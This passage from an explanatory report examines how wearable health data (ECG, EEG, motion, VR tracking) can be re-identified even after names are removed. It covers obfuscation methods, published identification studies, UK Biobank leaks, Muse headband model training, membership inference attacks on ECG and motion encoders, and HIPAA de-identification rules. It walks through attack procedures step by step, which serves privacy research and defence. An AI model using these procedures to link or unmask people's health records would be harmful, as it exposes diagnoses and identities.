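The same signals also reveal age, sex and illness. Men tend to have taller ECG spikes, women tend to have a longer interval between the spike and the end of the T wave, and the signal takes longer to reach the heart's lower chambers as people get older. TransECG identified both sex and age group (out of five) with 89.9 percent accuracy. *REAN* (Ki, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported 97.4 percent accuracy for sex and 97.6 percent for age group in a set of 186 people, and 97.8 percent for heart rhythm (normal, atrial fibrillation or one of two kinds of extra beat). But each of the 186 people was in both the training and the test data, so the models may have matched some test recordings to people in the training data and reused their age and sex. A model also detected stress from the wrist data in WESAD, with an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

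Researchers who share ECGs want to keep the information about illness and hide the rest. The simplest approach is to add random noise, which Lange and colleagues tried on the wrist signals. With moderate noise, their best attack identified 25 percent of people when it used all the sensors and 42 percent when it used the most revealing ones, down from 100 percent. The stress detector's score fell from 0.88 to 0.71. Far more noise cut identification to between 12 and 16 percent, still about twice the rate of guessing, but made the stress detector useless.

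Ki and colleagues developed REAN, a neural network that makes small changes to an ECG that depend on the recording. It takes eight seconds of ECG, or 2,000 readings, and raises or lowers each reading by up to 8 percent of the difference between the lowest and highest. The altered ECG still looks ordinary, and other software can use it.

During REAN's training, a separate model diagnosed the heart rhythm from each altered ECG, and three others tried to determine the person's identity, sex and age group. REAN's score improved when the rhythm model was right, when the other three were wrong, and when the altered trace stayed close to the original.

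The team thinks this works because identity depends mostly on the shape of the QRS complex, while rhythm diagnosis depends on the timing of beats and on the P and T waves. They calculated which small changes to an ECG would most affect each model, treating each set of changes as a direction in a space with 2,000 dimensions. The directions for identity and diagnosis were almost exactly at right angles, so a change can affect one without much affecting the other. As the team points out, two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly at right angles, so the test results are better evidence than the angle.

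The table compares REAN with random noise across the whole signal and with noise only in the parts that TransECG relied on most, the QRS complex and the interval before it. It shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| | Original | Noise everywhere | Noise in key parts | REAN | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 96.4 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Sex | 97.4 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 14.2 | 50 |
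| Age group | 97.6 | 30.4 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Heart rhythm | 97.8 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 97.4 | – |

Adding noise to the whole recording hid people's identities but made the diagnosis no more accurate than calling every recording normal, which would be right about 77 percent of the time. Adding noise only to the key parts hurt the diagnosis just as much and left a quarter of people identifiable. REAN lowered accuracy on heart rhythm by only 0.4 percentage points.

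REAN was trained using feedback from the same model that measured this loss, so a different model or a cardiologist might find more damage. The team tested only single-lead recordings and four types of rhythm. They didn't check whether the altered ECGs still show signs of other conditions, such as heart failure, or whether they are good enough for training a foundation model.

REAN also hides sex less well than its results suggest. An attacker who knows the model is right only 14.2 percent of the time can reverse every answer and be right 85.8 percent of the time. Accuracy this far below guessing means that REAN has learned to mislead these particular models, and the information may still be in the signal. In tests with three other types of network, trained on unaltered ECGs, the identification rate was 2.6 to 9.2 percent, which is low but well above guessing.

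Smoothing the altered ECGs with four standard filters didn't undo the change, and the identity model was right at most 1.2 percent of the time. A neural network trained to clean up noisy ECGs raised this to 3.6 percent and accuracy on age group to 39.8 percent.

Retraining the identity model on altered ECGs removed most of the protection. When a fifth of its training data was altered ECGs labelled with the right person, the model identified the person in 59 percent of the altered test recordings. When all of the training data was altered, it identified the person in 88.6 percent and got the sex right 93.8 percent of the time. REAN always makes the same change to the same recording, so its changes follow a pattern that another network can learn.

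Ki and colleagues call this a worst case because the attacker needs a large set of altered ECGs labeled with names. But someone trying to link records already has named ECGs, so if they can run REAN, they could easily make this set by passing those ECGs through it, then train on the output. The protection therefore depends partly on keeping REAN secret, which is difficult if many hospitals use it. The team describes REAN as practical obfuscation and says that a formal limit on what leaks would require adding randomness to the changes.

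## What the high success rates in 72 identification studies do and do not show

*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reviewed 72 studies that tried to identify people from worn sensors, selected from 17,625 records in five research databases. The software typically picked the right person 86 to 100 percent of the time. About half the studies didn't report how much recording they needed. Among those that did, the minimum ranged from 1 to 300 seconds.

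Together, the studies used 20 kinds of sensor. Seventeen studies used EEG, 15 used motion sensors and eight used ECG. Only four used the optical pulse sensor found in most smartwatches. A few used signals that consumer devices rarely record, such as chest vibrations from each heartbeat. The table gives some examples.

| What the sensor recorded | People | Length of recording | Identified correctly (%) |
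| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain activity at rest, from a headband | 46 | 2 seconds | 95.5 |
| Walking, from a wristband | 30 | 10 seconds | 100 |
| ECG, from clothing with sensors | 33 | 10 heartbeats | 96.0 |
| Typing, from motion sensors | 34 | 30 seconds | 99.2 |
| Brushing teeth, from a smartwatch | 51 | 50 seconds | 96 |

The usual checklists for judging a study's quality suit clinical research, and none of the 72 studies was clinical, so the review team wrote its own. It rated 64 studies as high quality and eight as moderate, and detected no bias in any. But most studies recorded each person in a single session or in several close together, so an experiment could get a high rating without resembling an attack on a shared dataset.

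The selection rules also favoured success, because a study qualified only if it showed that identification or logging in worked. A team that tried and failed to recognise people from skin temperature would probably not have qualified, so the range of 86 to 100 percent describes attempts that succeeded.

Chikwetu and colleagues concluded that data holders can reduce the risk of re-identification but can't remove it, and that withholding names may not be enough. They didn't want anyone to use this to argue against sharing. They suggested limiting access to trained and approved researchers, and developing protective methods such as synthetic data.

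### Logging in and being searched for

Many of the experiments tested ways of logging in, such as unlocking a phone or headset when it recognises its owner's heartbeat or walk. The owner wants this to work, so she wears the device properly, makes whatever movement it needs and tries again if it fails. The device compares her signal only with her own stored recording. Someone trying to identify people in a shared dataset must instead use whatever the study recorded and compare it with everyone on his list.

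An error rate that is tolerable for a log-in can therefore make a search useless. A headset that wrongly unlocks for one stranger in 100 keeps most thieves out. If the same software searched records from 10,000 people, it would wrongly match about 100 of them.

*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair et al., 2024) describes log-in research for virtual reality (VR) in which users perform a "motion password". Other experiments prompt a useful movement by having people catch and throw back a virtual ball. The paper also notes that an identification attack works much like a log-in, because both match new data to a person's earlier data. The log-in studies are thus good evidence that these signals differ between people, but their accuracy figures apply to people who cooperate.

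### How many strangers would also match

Every study in the review had a complete list of its participants, so all of them were closed-set tests, like most of the NHANES experiment. In an open-set test, the person sought may be missing from the list, and the software will sometimes accept a stranger instead, as happened in the ECG linkage attack.

The expected number of false candidates is the number of strangers in the pool multiplied by the share of them that the software wrongly accepts. Suppose this share is 0.1 percent. The software would then return about one stranger from a pool of 1,000 people and about 1,000 strangers from a pool of a million. The right person would be among the names returned only if she is in the pool and the software accepts her.

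Knowing a few facts about a person reduces the number of people a record has to be compared with. Suppose a data buyer has the unnamed record of Joan Pickett, the fictional heart study participant, and a list of a million named fitness-app users that includes her. Half of the users are women, one in 50 is aged 53, one in 50 lives in Minnesota and one in 4,000 lives in Duluth. The table shows how many strangers the same software would accept as matches as the buyer narrows the list.

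| Users still on the list | Number | Expected false candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Women | 500,000 | 500 |
| Women aged 53 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Women aged 53 in Minnesota | 200 | 0.2 |
| Women aged 53 in Duluth | about 3 | 0.003 |

Knowing a woman's sex, age and state leaves the buyer with 200 women to search, and about four searches in five would return no false matches. Adding the town leaves only three women, so the buyer hardly needs the sensor data. Demographic details also contributed most to identification in the NHANES accelerometer study. Withholding the town, as Stanford did when it removed postcodes from OpenMHC, keeps the number of women to search at 200.

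The calculation assumes that the software confuses any two people equally often. But two women of the same age probably move more alike than two people picked at random, so the software would accept a larger share of the women left on the list. It might also fail to recognise Joan Pickett herself.

### More than 50,000 players of one game

All but four of the 72 studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the largest had 421, so their results are a poor guide to how often identification would succeed among 30,000 people.

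Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality*, reviewed 134 papers on motion data from VR and similar headsets. They note that 50 percent accuracy is no better than guessing between two candidates, but far better than guessing among 55,000, where a guess would be right about 0.0018 percent of the time. Half of the papers on protecting this data tested 61 people or fewer. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy for several numbers of candidates, so that others can compare their results.

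Identification sometimes works even when the list of candidates is long. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, studied 55,541 people who play Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice blocks in time to music. The players lived in more than 40 countries and had uploaded recordings of their games to a public leaderboard. The headset and the two hand controllers record their own position and angle, usually between 60 and 144 times a second.

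The team summarised the second before and the second after each cut in 232 numbers. Most describe the position and movement of the head and hands. Another 22 describe the block and the cut, so that the software can compare how different players respond to the same thing.

The team trained on five minutes of play from each person. A single model covering everyone would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so the researchers trained ten models on about 5,500 players each, then shuffled the players into new groups and trained ten more. Both sets tend to pick the right player, but their wrong answers usually differ, so combining them improves accuracy. A few extra models separate players whom the others often confused.

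The training and test recordings came from different sessions, and in almost all cases from different days. The table shows how often the software's first choice was right.

| Length of test recording | Accuracy among 55,541 players (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 48.5 |
| 10 seconds | 73.2 |
| 1 minute | 92.8 |
| 100 seconds | 94.3 |

Distinguishing 55,541 people takes about 16 bits of information, because 16 yes-or-no answers can separate 2¹⁶, or 65,536, people. Nair and colleagues estimate that eight of the 232 numbers provide about 12 bits, enough to tell about 4,000 people apart. These eight numbers seem to reflect the player's height and arm length, so a study that identifies a few hundred people in headsets may be relying on little more than body size. Identifying 55,000 players took more information, and movement patterns supplied 74 percent of what the models used.

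Experienced players were also easier to recognise. The software identified the roughly 5,000 players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5 percent of the time, and did much worse on players with five or fewer. All players had the same amount of training data, so the team thinks experienced players develop a consistent style.

This experiment is good evidence against the objection that identification works only in small groups, but it is weaker evidence about watches and rings. A watch doesn't record its wearer's head height, and its wearers aren't all responding to identical blocks. The wrist-sensor method of Koffman and colleagues, tested on far fewer people, was right only about one time in 20 on a later day. The VR test was also closed-set, meaning every test recording came from one of the 55,541 players.

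### Weeks later, and in other games

When an experiment takes its training and test data from the same session, the software may partly recognise the session instead of the person. Miller and colleagues measured this effect in 183 people who attended eight weekly class sessions in VR. They trained a neural network on up to 30 minutes of data from one session per person. It recognised 79 people when the test data came from the same session, but only 20 when the data came from a different one.

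They then trained the network on each week and tested it on each of the other weeks. They scored it with a multi-person version of AUROC, which, unlike plain accuracy, doesn't depend on how many people are on the list. They estimated a score of 0.863 for sessions one week apart and 0.744 for sessions seven weeks apart, where guessing would score 0.5. Everyone wore the same headset throughout the course, which may have made them easier to recognise.

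Training on more sessions improved the results. Short recordings from several weeks were better for training than a long recording from one week, probably because they contain more of a person's ordinary variation. After training on the first six weeks, the network recognised 77.6 percent of people from about 50 minutes of data from the last two weeks. A shared dataset that follows someone for a year has hundreds of days of training data, so the low accuracy after training on one session may understate what an attacker could do with such a dataset.

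Miller and colleagues also applied their rate of decline to the much higher scores from Beat Saber players, and estimated that accuracy within a group of ten people would take more than 40 weeks to fall to 90 percent. They advise caution about this estimate, which assumes that gamers' movements change at the same rate as those of people in class discussions, and that the rate stays constant for most of a year.

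Two other results suggest what happens outside these conditions. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 field study in which accuracy fell from 86 to 71 percent over time, and gives this as a reason for log-in systems to renew their stored recordings about every nine months. It also cites a team that recognised people across five different VR games with 78.5 percent accuracy, which suggests that identification doesn't depend on everyone doing the same task.

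### From a match to a name

The experiments in the review matched recordings to participants whom the researchers already knew. None took a recording from an unknown group of people and found someone's name. Chikwetu and colleagues themselves say that matching data is not re-identification unless the attacker also has identifying details.

Hallaj and colleagues use the term pseudo-reidentification to describe this gap. The journal version of their paper, *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI research* (2025), lists accuracies of 55.8 to 97.4 percent for the heart and pulse signals that fitness devices record, 86.8 percent for glucose data and 91 to 100 percent for ECGs. The ECG studies all used public databases that contain no names.

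There is little evidence on how often a match leads to a person's name. Aguelal and Palmieri, in *De-Anonymization of Health Data* (2025), searched papers published since 2010 for practical attacks on health data. Of the 1,170 papers they found, only 17 described an attack and measured how well it worked. Those attacks targeted genetic data, medical records, brain scans, ECGs and wearable data.

These studies are demonstrations and simulations by researchers, including the test by Lange and colleagues on 15 volunteers' wrist signals. They can't show how often real attacks happen, because a data buyer who identifies someone has no reason to publish the result. Research teams whose attacks fail may not publish either, which would make the published success rates too high.

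In the best-known re-identification of a real person, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a file of state employees' health insurance data in the 1990s. She did it by matching medical records without names to public voter registrations, and used no sensor data.

UK Biobank shares genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, without their names, with approved researchers. Some of these researchers recently posted parts of the data online by accident, along with their computer code. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

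In March 2026 a Guardian reporter found a volunteer's hospital diagnoses in de-identified UK Biobank data, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. The volunteer had given the reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, wrote to participants that in 14 years of sharing data the organisation had no evidence of anyone identifying a participant against their will. He didn't regard the newspaper's match as a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. Rocher and Morley accuse UK Biobank of playing down the exposure in their BMJ editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. They argue that records containing common demographic and health details are often unique, and that the reporter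 needed only two easily known facts.

More than 20,000 researchers have had access to the data, so 14 years without a known case is some reassurance. But UK Biobank would be unlikely to hear about a successful attack unless the attacker admitted it or used the information in a way that revealed it. The Guardian's test involved one willing person, so it can't show how common such matches would be, but a colleague or an ex-partner who knew when she was born and what surgery she had could have found her in the file.

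UK Biobank uses controlled access: it reviews each researcher's application and requires a contract that forbids passing on the data. This didn't prevent the leaks, and UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. It has since moved most research to its own online platform and now searches code-sharing websites for participants' data every day.

In April 2026 UK Biobank found de-identified participant data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The website removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Stanford's contract for OpenMHC also would not bind someone who obtained a leaked copy, because that person would never have accepted it.

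## The Muse headband: what training an AI model on de-identified recordings exposes

In November 2026, the magazine Science reported that Interaxon, the Canadian company that makes the Muse headband, had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its customers' EEG recordings without explicitly telling them. The headband records EEG during sleep and meditation. Science investigated for a year with the AI Accountability Network of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. UK Biobank's volunteers, by contrast, joined a research project knowing that scientists would study their data.

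Interaxon removed names and email addresses before it trained the model, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*. When Science asked about the training, Nadia Kumentas, the company's chief marketing officer, agreed that users should be explicitly informed. Interaxon then changed its privacy policy to say that it uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models, but the model had already learned from earlier customers' data.

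The result is a foundation model for brain signals, similar in purpose to the models that Google and Apple built from heart rate and movement. Such a model may learn to recognise patterns associated with seizures, but the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's can, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). Fifty thousand hours is about 6,250 nights of eight hours, far less than Apple's 2.5 billion hours. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that the industry holds tens of millions of hours of EEG and that several companies are using their recordings to build similar models.

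### The privacy policies of 57 companies

The investigators reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly said they would not sell it, and more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to a new owner if the company was bought. About a quarter had no privacy policy that applied to the recordings, because eleven had policies that covered only website visitors and four had no policy at all.

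These figures describe what companies leave themselves free to do, and a company that doesn't rule out selling data may never sell any. The clause about new owners probably matters most to customers, because a company can go out of business while its recordings keep their value. Someone who trusts the maker of her headband has no say in who will own her recordings in ten years. What the new owner may do with them depends partly on whether the law still treats de-identified EEG as personal data.

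Similarly, a 2024 survey by the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns to protect brain data, found that 29 of 30 companies appeared to have access to their customers' neural data. The Pulitzer Center's *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data* compares the collection of neural data with the technology industry's older practice of collecting location, browsing history, heart rate and DNA. Bradbury says companies have a commercial reason to collect brainwave data from their customers, since the data are hard to get any other way.

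### Recognising people from their brain activity

EEG recordings can identify people even after their names and email addresses are removed. In 2018 researchers at Korea University recorded 17 people at rest and identified them from the recordings with a mean accuracy of 88.4 percent, compared with about 6 percent by guessing. The headband experiment in the review by Chikwetu and colleagues achieved higher accuracy with 46 people.

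The 88.4 percent accuracy was measured among only 17 people, and it would probably be lower with more candidates. If each wrong candidate had the same independent chance of looking like a better match than the right person, that chance would be about 0.8 percent, and accuracy among 100 people would be about 47 percent. The real decline would probably be slower, because most errors tend to involve a few people with similar brain activity.

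The Muse headband has fewer electrodes than a clinical EEG system, so identifying someone from its recordings is harder. But it can record for a whole night, which gives an attacker far more data than a short test. Tech Times UK notes that the research on clinical EEG doesn't establish the same risk for Muse.

The same caution applies to what EEG reveals about a person's mind and health. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that resting brain activity could give some insight into personality and cognitive ability. A University of Southern California paper on anonymising EEG discusses earlier evidence that the signal contains information about mental health, neurological conditions and past substance use. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) describes consumer devices more broadly as able to process and transmit data about what people think, feel and intend. A headband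 maker has its customers' accounts, so it could try to infer such things about them.

### How an attacker tests a trained model

A company may keep its recordings private and share only the trained model, which consists of millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. An attacker can still use membership inference to test whether a particular person's data was used to train the model.

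*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, published in April 2026, tested this on encoders its own team had trained. Some of them learned by reconstructing short stretches of ECG in which half the readings were hidden, in blocks of 50.

To attack such an encoder, an attacker who already has an ECG of Joan Pickett, perhaps from a fitness app, cuts it into ten-second stretches. He submits each stretch with parts hidden, and the service returns the average error in the redrawn parts. He repeats this with eight fixed patterns of gaps and averages the results for each stretch. A model may have memorised only some of a person's heartbeats, so from up to 2,000 stretches he keeps the 50 with the smallest error and averages those into a single score for her.

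He then runs the same procedure on people he knows were not in the training data and sets a cutoff so that only one in 100 of them has an error below it. If the cutoff is 0.10 and the error for Joan is 0.08, he concludes that her ECG was in the training data. He may be wrong, because one in 100 people outside the training data would also fall below the cutoff.

Other encoders use contrastive training. The software makes two slightly altered copies of each stretch of recording, and the encoder learns to give both copies similar embeddings and to give different stretches different ones. To test such an encoder, the attacker makes altered copies of Joan's ECG and measures how similar their embeddings are. Unusually similar embeddings suggest that the encoder was trained on her heartbeat.

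An attacker who receives the embeddings themselves can also average all of Joan's embeddings into one and measure its distance from the five nearest embeddings of people he knows were in the training data. This takes more preparation, since he must already know who some of the participants are.

### Results for ECG encoders

The team trained encoders separately on each of five public ECG datasets and measured how well each attack distinguished people in the training data from outsiders. The table shows the AUROC for one contrastive encoder and one gap-filling encoder, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

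| Training data | Contrastive, single score | Contrastive, embeddings | Gap-filling, single score | Gap-filling, embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long ECGs from a wearable device | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Heart-failure patients | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Day-long clinical recordings | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Irregular heartbeats | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| High blood pressure | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

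With embeddings from a contrastive encoder, the attack perfectly separated participants from outsiders in two of the datasets, but each test included very few people. All the other detection rates reported for embeddings in these two datasets are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each test had about seven participants and a similar number of outsiders. One false alarm among seven outsiders is a rate of 14 percent, so a test this small can't show that an attack keeps its false alarms to 1 percent.

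The outsiders also came from other datasets, with different equipment and different patients. The original recordings had between 128 and 1,000 readings a second, and the team converted them all to 250, which can leave traces that a neural network picks up. As in the ECG linkage experiment, a high score may therefore mean that the attack recognised the dataset, not the person. The team accepts this and argues that linking someone to a hospital is itself a privacy breach. That is reasonable, but an attacker who already has the ECG may well know where it was recorded.

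The paper concludes that small datasets and those from a single institution are the most exposed. The day-long clinical recordings fit this conclusion poorly. They total about 147 hours, or roughly seven day-long recordings, about half as many as in the heart-failure set, yet the attacks on them were much weaker. Equipment, or something else the people in a dataset share, may matter as much as the number of people.

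The blood-pressure dataset is the largest, and its results are probably the best guide to how a bigger model would behave. When the team set the cutoff to wrongly flag 1 percent of non-participants, the embedding attack on the contrastive encoder detected 26 percent of participants. At those rates, a data buyer with ECGs from 1,000 customers, ten of whom took part, would correctly identify about three participants and wrongly flag about ten other customers.

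Restricting what the service returns helped with some encoders but not others. Contrastive encoders leaked more through their embeddings than through a single score. The gap-filling encoder trained on wearable ECGs leaked more through its single error figure (AUROC 0.94) than through its embeddings (0.75). A company that withholds embeddings but returns an error figure, for instance to warn users of a poor recording, may be releasing the more revealing output. Training a small classifier on the scores didn't reliably strengthen the attack. It lowered the AUROC for the gap-filling encoder from 0.94 to 0.72 but raised it on the blood-pressure data from 0.49 to 0.67.

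The harm from a successful attack depends on what the people in the training data have in common. Membership in the heart-failure set reveals a diagnosis, but someone who learns that a woman's EEG was in Interaxon's training data learns mainly that she used a Muse headband.

### Embeddings sent in place of recordings

Some health services export embeddings to partners, who use them to search for similar patients or to train further models. These embeddings can still expose patients even though the partner never receives the ECG or EEG, because an embedding that is useful for diagnosis has to keep much of what is distinctive about the recording. Bradbury cites a 2026 study from the University of South-Eastern Norway, which found that features derived from EEG, like the recordings themselves, can contain sensitive patient-specific information.

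An attacker who can run the same encoder could attempt a linkage attack without any raw data from the partner, by turning a named recording into an embedding and looking for the closest one in the exported file. The ECG experiment doesn't show how often this would work, because it measured whether embeddings reveal participation and did not try to match them to individuals. It does show that a contrastive encoder's embeddings can reveal participation more clearly than a single score does, so a partner who receives them still holds sensitive data.

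### Results for motion sensors

*Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) tested encoders for data from accelerometers and gyroscopes (rotation sensors). The attacker knows nothing about how the developer trained the encoder and can only submit readings and see the embeddings it returns.

Each reading covers 120 time steps, with six values at each. The attacker first uses the amount of rapid variation in the signal to judge whether the person was moving or still. He then makes 100 altered copies of the reading. In each copy, he flattens 20 steps at a random place if the person was moving, or multiplies the accelerometer values by a random factor between 10 and 40 if the person was still. Finally, he measures the distance between each copy's embedding and the original's.

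The attack depends on how much these distances vary. Zhao and colleagues reason that an encoder that has memorised a reading will still recognise some altered copies and fail on others, so the distances will be uneven. They expect the distances for an unfamiliar reading to vary less. The table shows results at a cutoff that wrongly flags 1 percent of readings from outsiders. "Found" is the percentage of training participants' readings that the attack flagged, and "correct" is the percentage of flagged readings that came from training participants.

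| Dataset | People in training data | Contrastive: found | Contrastive: correct | Gap-filling: found | Gap-filling: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHAR | 7 | 8.6 | 90 | 4.5 | 81 |
| MotionSense | 21 | 4.6 | 80 | 0.6 | 20 |
| UCI | 21 | 0.9 | 46 | 1.2 | 54 |

The attack worked best on HHAR, where the encoders had memorised most. A classifier built on the gap-filling encoder had an average error score of 0.002 on its seven training participants and 0.735 on new people. On UCI the attack was no better than chance. HHAR had only two outsiders, so some of the attack's success there may reflect how those two people moved.

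The "correct" column also makes the attack look more accurate than it would be if few readings came from participants. The figures fit a test in which half of the readings did. If only one in 100 did, the best result in the table would fall from 90 percent correct to about 8 percent. However, the attack judges each reading separately, and someone with a week of a person's movements could combine thousands of weak results, as the ECG attack did.

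Attackers did better when they had more information. An older attack that uses activity labels and a classifier trained on the same data found 21 percent of participants' readings in HHAR from the contrastive encoder and was correct 95 percent of the time. Publishing a finished activity-recognition model along with the encoder may therefore expose more than publishing the encoder alone.

### Defences and their cost

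Shorter training gave no consistent protection against these leaks, even though memorisation is the usual explanation for them. Zhao and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder for 200, 500 and 1,000 passes through the data, and in some tests the attack was stronger after 200 passes than after 1,000. Stopping early can also make the encoder less useful. Smaller models didn't reliably help either, and a simple three-layer network was sometimes easier to attack than larger ones.

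Adding altered copies of the data is a standard way to reduce memorising, but contrastive training already depends on such copies. An earlier attack on image encoders used the same alterations as the developer to find out which images were in the training set.

Differential privacy is the only defence in either paper that has a mathematical guarantee. In training, it usually means limiting how much any one example can change the model's weights and adding random noise to each update. Neither team tested it, though the ECG team names it as a direction for future work. Zhao and colleagues warn that the noise can considerably reduce the quality of the embeddings, so that models built on them perform badly. The ECG team adds that the noise must preserve the medically important shapes in the signal.

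The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as one example. Eight hours of EEG contain 2,880 ten-second segments, so limiting the influence of each segment does little to protect a person who contributed thousands of them. The developer has to limit the combined influence of everything that person contributed, which requires more noise or data from many more people.

Training on more people also helps protect privacy when no noise is added, but the total number of hours doesn't show how many people were recorded. Interaxon's 50,000 hours could be one eight-hour night from each of 6,250 customers or a year of nights from 17. A model trained on 17 people would have far more opportunity to memorise each of them.

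### What withdrawal can achieve after training

Bradbury says that removing the influence of people's recordings after training is extremely difficult. To see why, suppose a model with only one weight estimates resting heart rate by starting at zero and moving halfway towards each new person's value.

| Step | With Joan | Without Joan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Joan, 60 | 30 | – |
| Ben, 80 | 55 | 40 |
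| Cara, 70 | 62.5 | 55 |

Joan's data moved the weight up by 30. Subtracting 30 from the final weight of 62.5 gives 32.5, but a model trained without her data would end at 55. Ben's and Cara's adjustments depended on where Joan's had left the weight, so they would have been different without her. In this tiny model, we can calculate that 7.5 of the final value is due to her. A foundation model has millions of interacting weights, adjusted over many passes through the data, and no simple calculation gives her share.

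The sure way to remove the influence of her recordings is to retrain the model without them, but doing that for every customer who withdraws would be expensive. A developer can prepare by training separate models on separate groups of people and retraining only the one that used her recordings, but each model then learns from less data and is usually less accurate.

Continuing to train the old model on new data takes less computation than training a new one, but it isn't a substitute. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their encoders using recordings from two new people with four kinds of phone, updating as little as the top layers or as much as the whole network. The attack could still identify readings from the original training data, and on UCI it worked better when they changed more of the gap-filling encoder.

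Withdrawal can still stop a company from collecting more recordings and, if it trains its next model from scratch, from using old ones in that model. It can also lead the company to delete the stored recordings, so that no one can steal, buy or leak them. Deletion probably matters more to a Muse customer than removing her traces from the model, because a night of EEG reveals much more than a few altered weights. Bradbury advises customers to ask companies about opting out and deletion.

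Interaxon can delete her recordings only if it can find them, and removing names can make that harder. If it kept a list linking each training recording to an account, it can look hers up. If it destroyed the list or never made one, it may be unable to tell which of the 50,000 hours are hers. Not having the list makes it harder for strangers to identify her, but it could also prevent her from withdrawing her data. If a company has already given the model to partners, deleting its own copy doesn't remove theirs.

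A customer would also have trouble checking whether a company had removed her data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that data owners use membership inference to audit models for unauthorised use. A positive result from a test with few false alarms would be useful evidence, but a negative result would mean little, since their method missed more than 90 percent of the readings in the training data.

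## What the law counts as de-identified or anonymous

Most privacy laws stop applying, or apply less strictly, once data pass a legal test for being de-identified or anonymous. The holder can then usually share or sell the data without asking the people described. The tests differ, so one law may let a file be shared freely while another restricts it.

Suppose the heart study's researchers want to share 30 days of Joan Pickett's record. The file has her heart rate and steps for every minute (86,400 values), the code P-7F3K92, shifted dates, the age band 50–54 and her sex. It leaves out her state and diagnosis.

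### HIPAA's two routes

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health data that hospitals and health insurers hold. Its Privacy Rule gives them two ways to de-identify it. Under one, called Safe Harbor, a hospital removes the 18 kinds of identifier listed in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the rule. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

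| In Joan Pickett's file | Position under Safe Harbor |
| --- | --- |
| Age band 50–54 | Allowed, because the list restricts only ages over 89 |
| Sex | Allowed, because it isn't on the list |
| Code P-7F3K92 | Allowed if the code is random and the hospital keeps the key to itself |
| Shifted dates | Doubtful |
| Heart rate and steps | Not on the list by name, but two entries might cover them |

It is doubtful that the list allows the shifted dates, because it bars every part of a date except the year. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this rule to the dates of test results and also bars parts or derivatives of anything on the list. The study calculates each shifted date from the real one, so it may count as a derivative. Numbering the days from 1 to 30 would avoid the problem but lose the day of the week, which Stanford preserved in OpenMHC by shifting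 dates in whole weeks.

HHS gives clinical trial record numbers as an example of an identifying number, so the study should create a new code for the shared file instead of reusing the one on Joan's trial paperwork.

Whether the heart rate and steps may stay in the data depends on how a hospital reads two entries on the list. One covers "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". An ECG that a log-in system stores to recognise a user resembles a fingerprint. Heart rate per minute fits this entry less well because it lacks the shape of the heartbeat and changes from day to day.

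The other entry covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which HHS explains as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows for identification. HHS gives the example of a record that lists someone's occupation as current president of a state university. Joan's month of steps distinguishes her, but it allows identification only if someone has another record to compare it with. HHS's examples don't include sensor recordings, and a hospital can plausibly conclude that the file passes.

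The choice between the two entries matters for another kind of release, the limited data set. This may include real dates and a person's town, but only for research, public health or running a health service, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Its list of forbidden items is shorter, and includes biometric identifiers but not unique characteristics. The hospital can therefore share Joan's heart rate this way if it is a unique characteristic, but not if it is a biometric identifier.

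Research on identifiability has little effect on Safe Harbor. According to HHS, knowing of studies that show how to identify people in such data does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge that someone could do it with the hospital's own file. A hospital can read the NHANES accelerometer study and still release minute-level step counts under Safe Harbor. It can no longer do so if it learns that the recipient has a table or an algorithm that would identify the patients. A hospital would be close to that position if it knew that the recipient ran Joan's walking app and held the same step counts under her name.

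The other route is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk that the anticipated recipient could identify someone is "very small", and document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk and requires no particular qualification or method. It suggests considering how consistently a feature recurs for the same person, who else holds it alongside names, and how well it distinguishes people.

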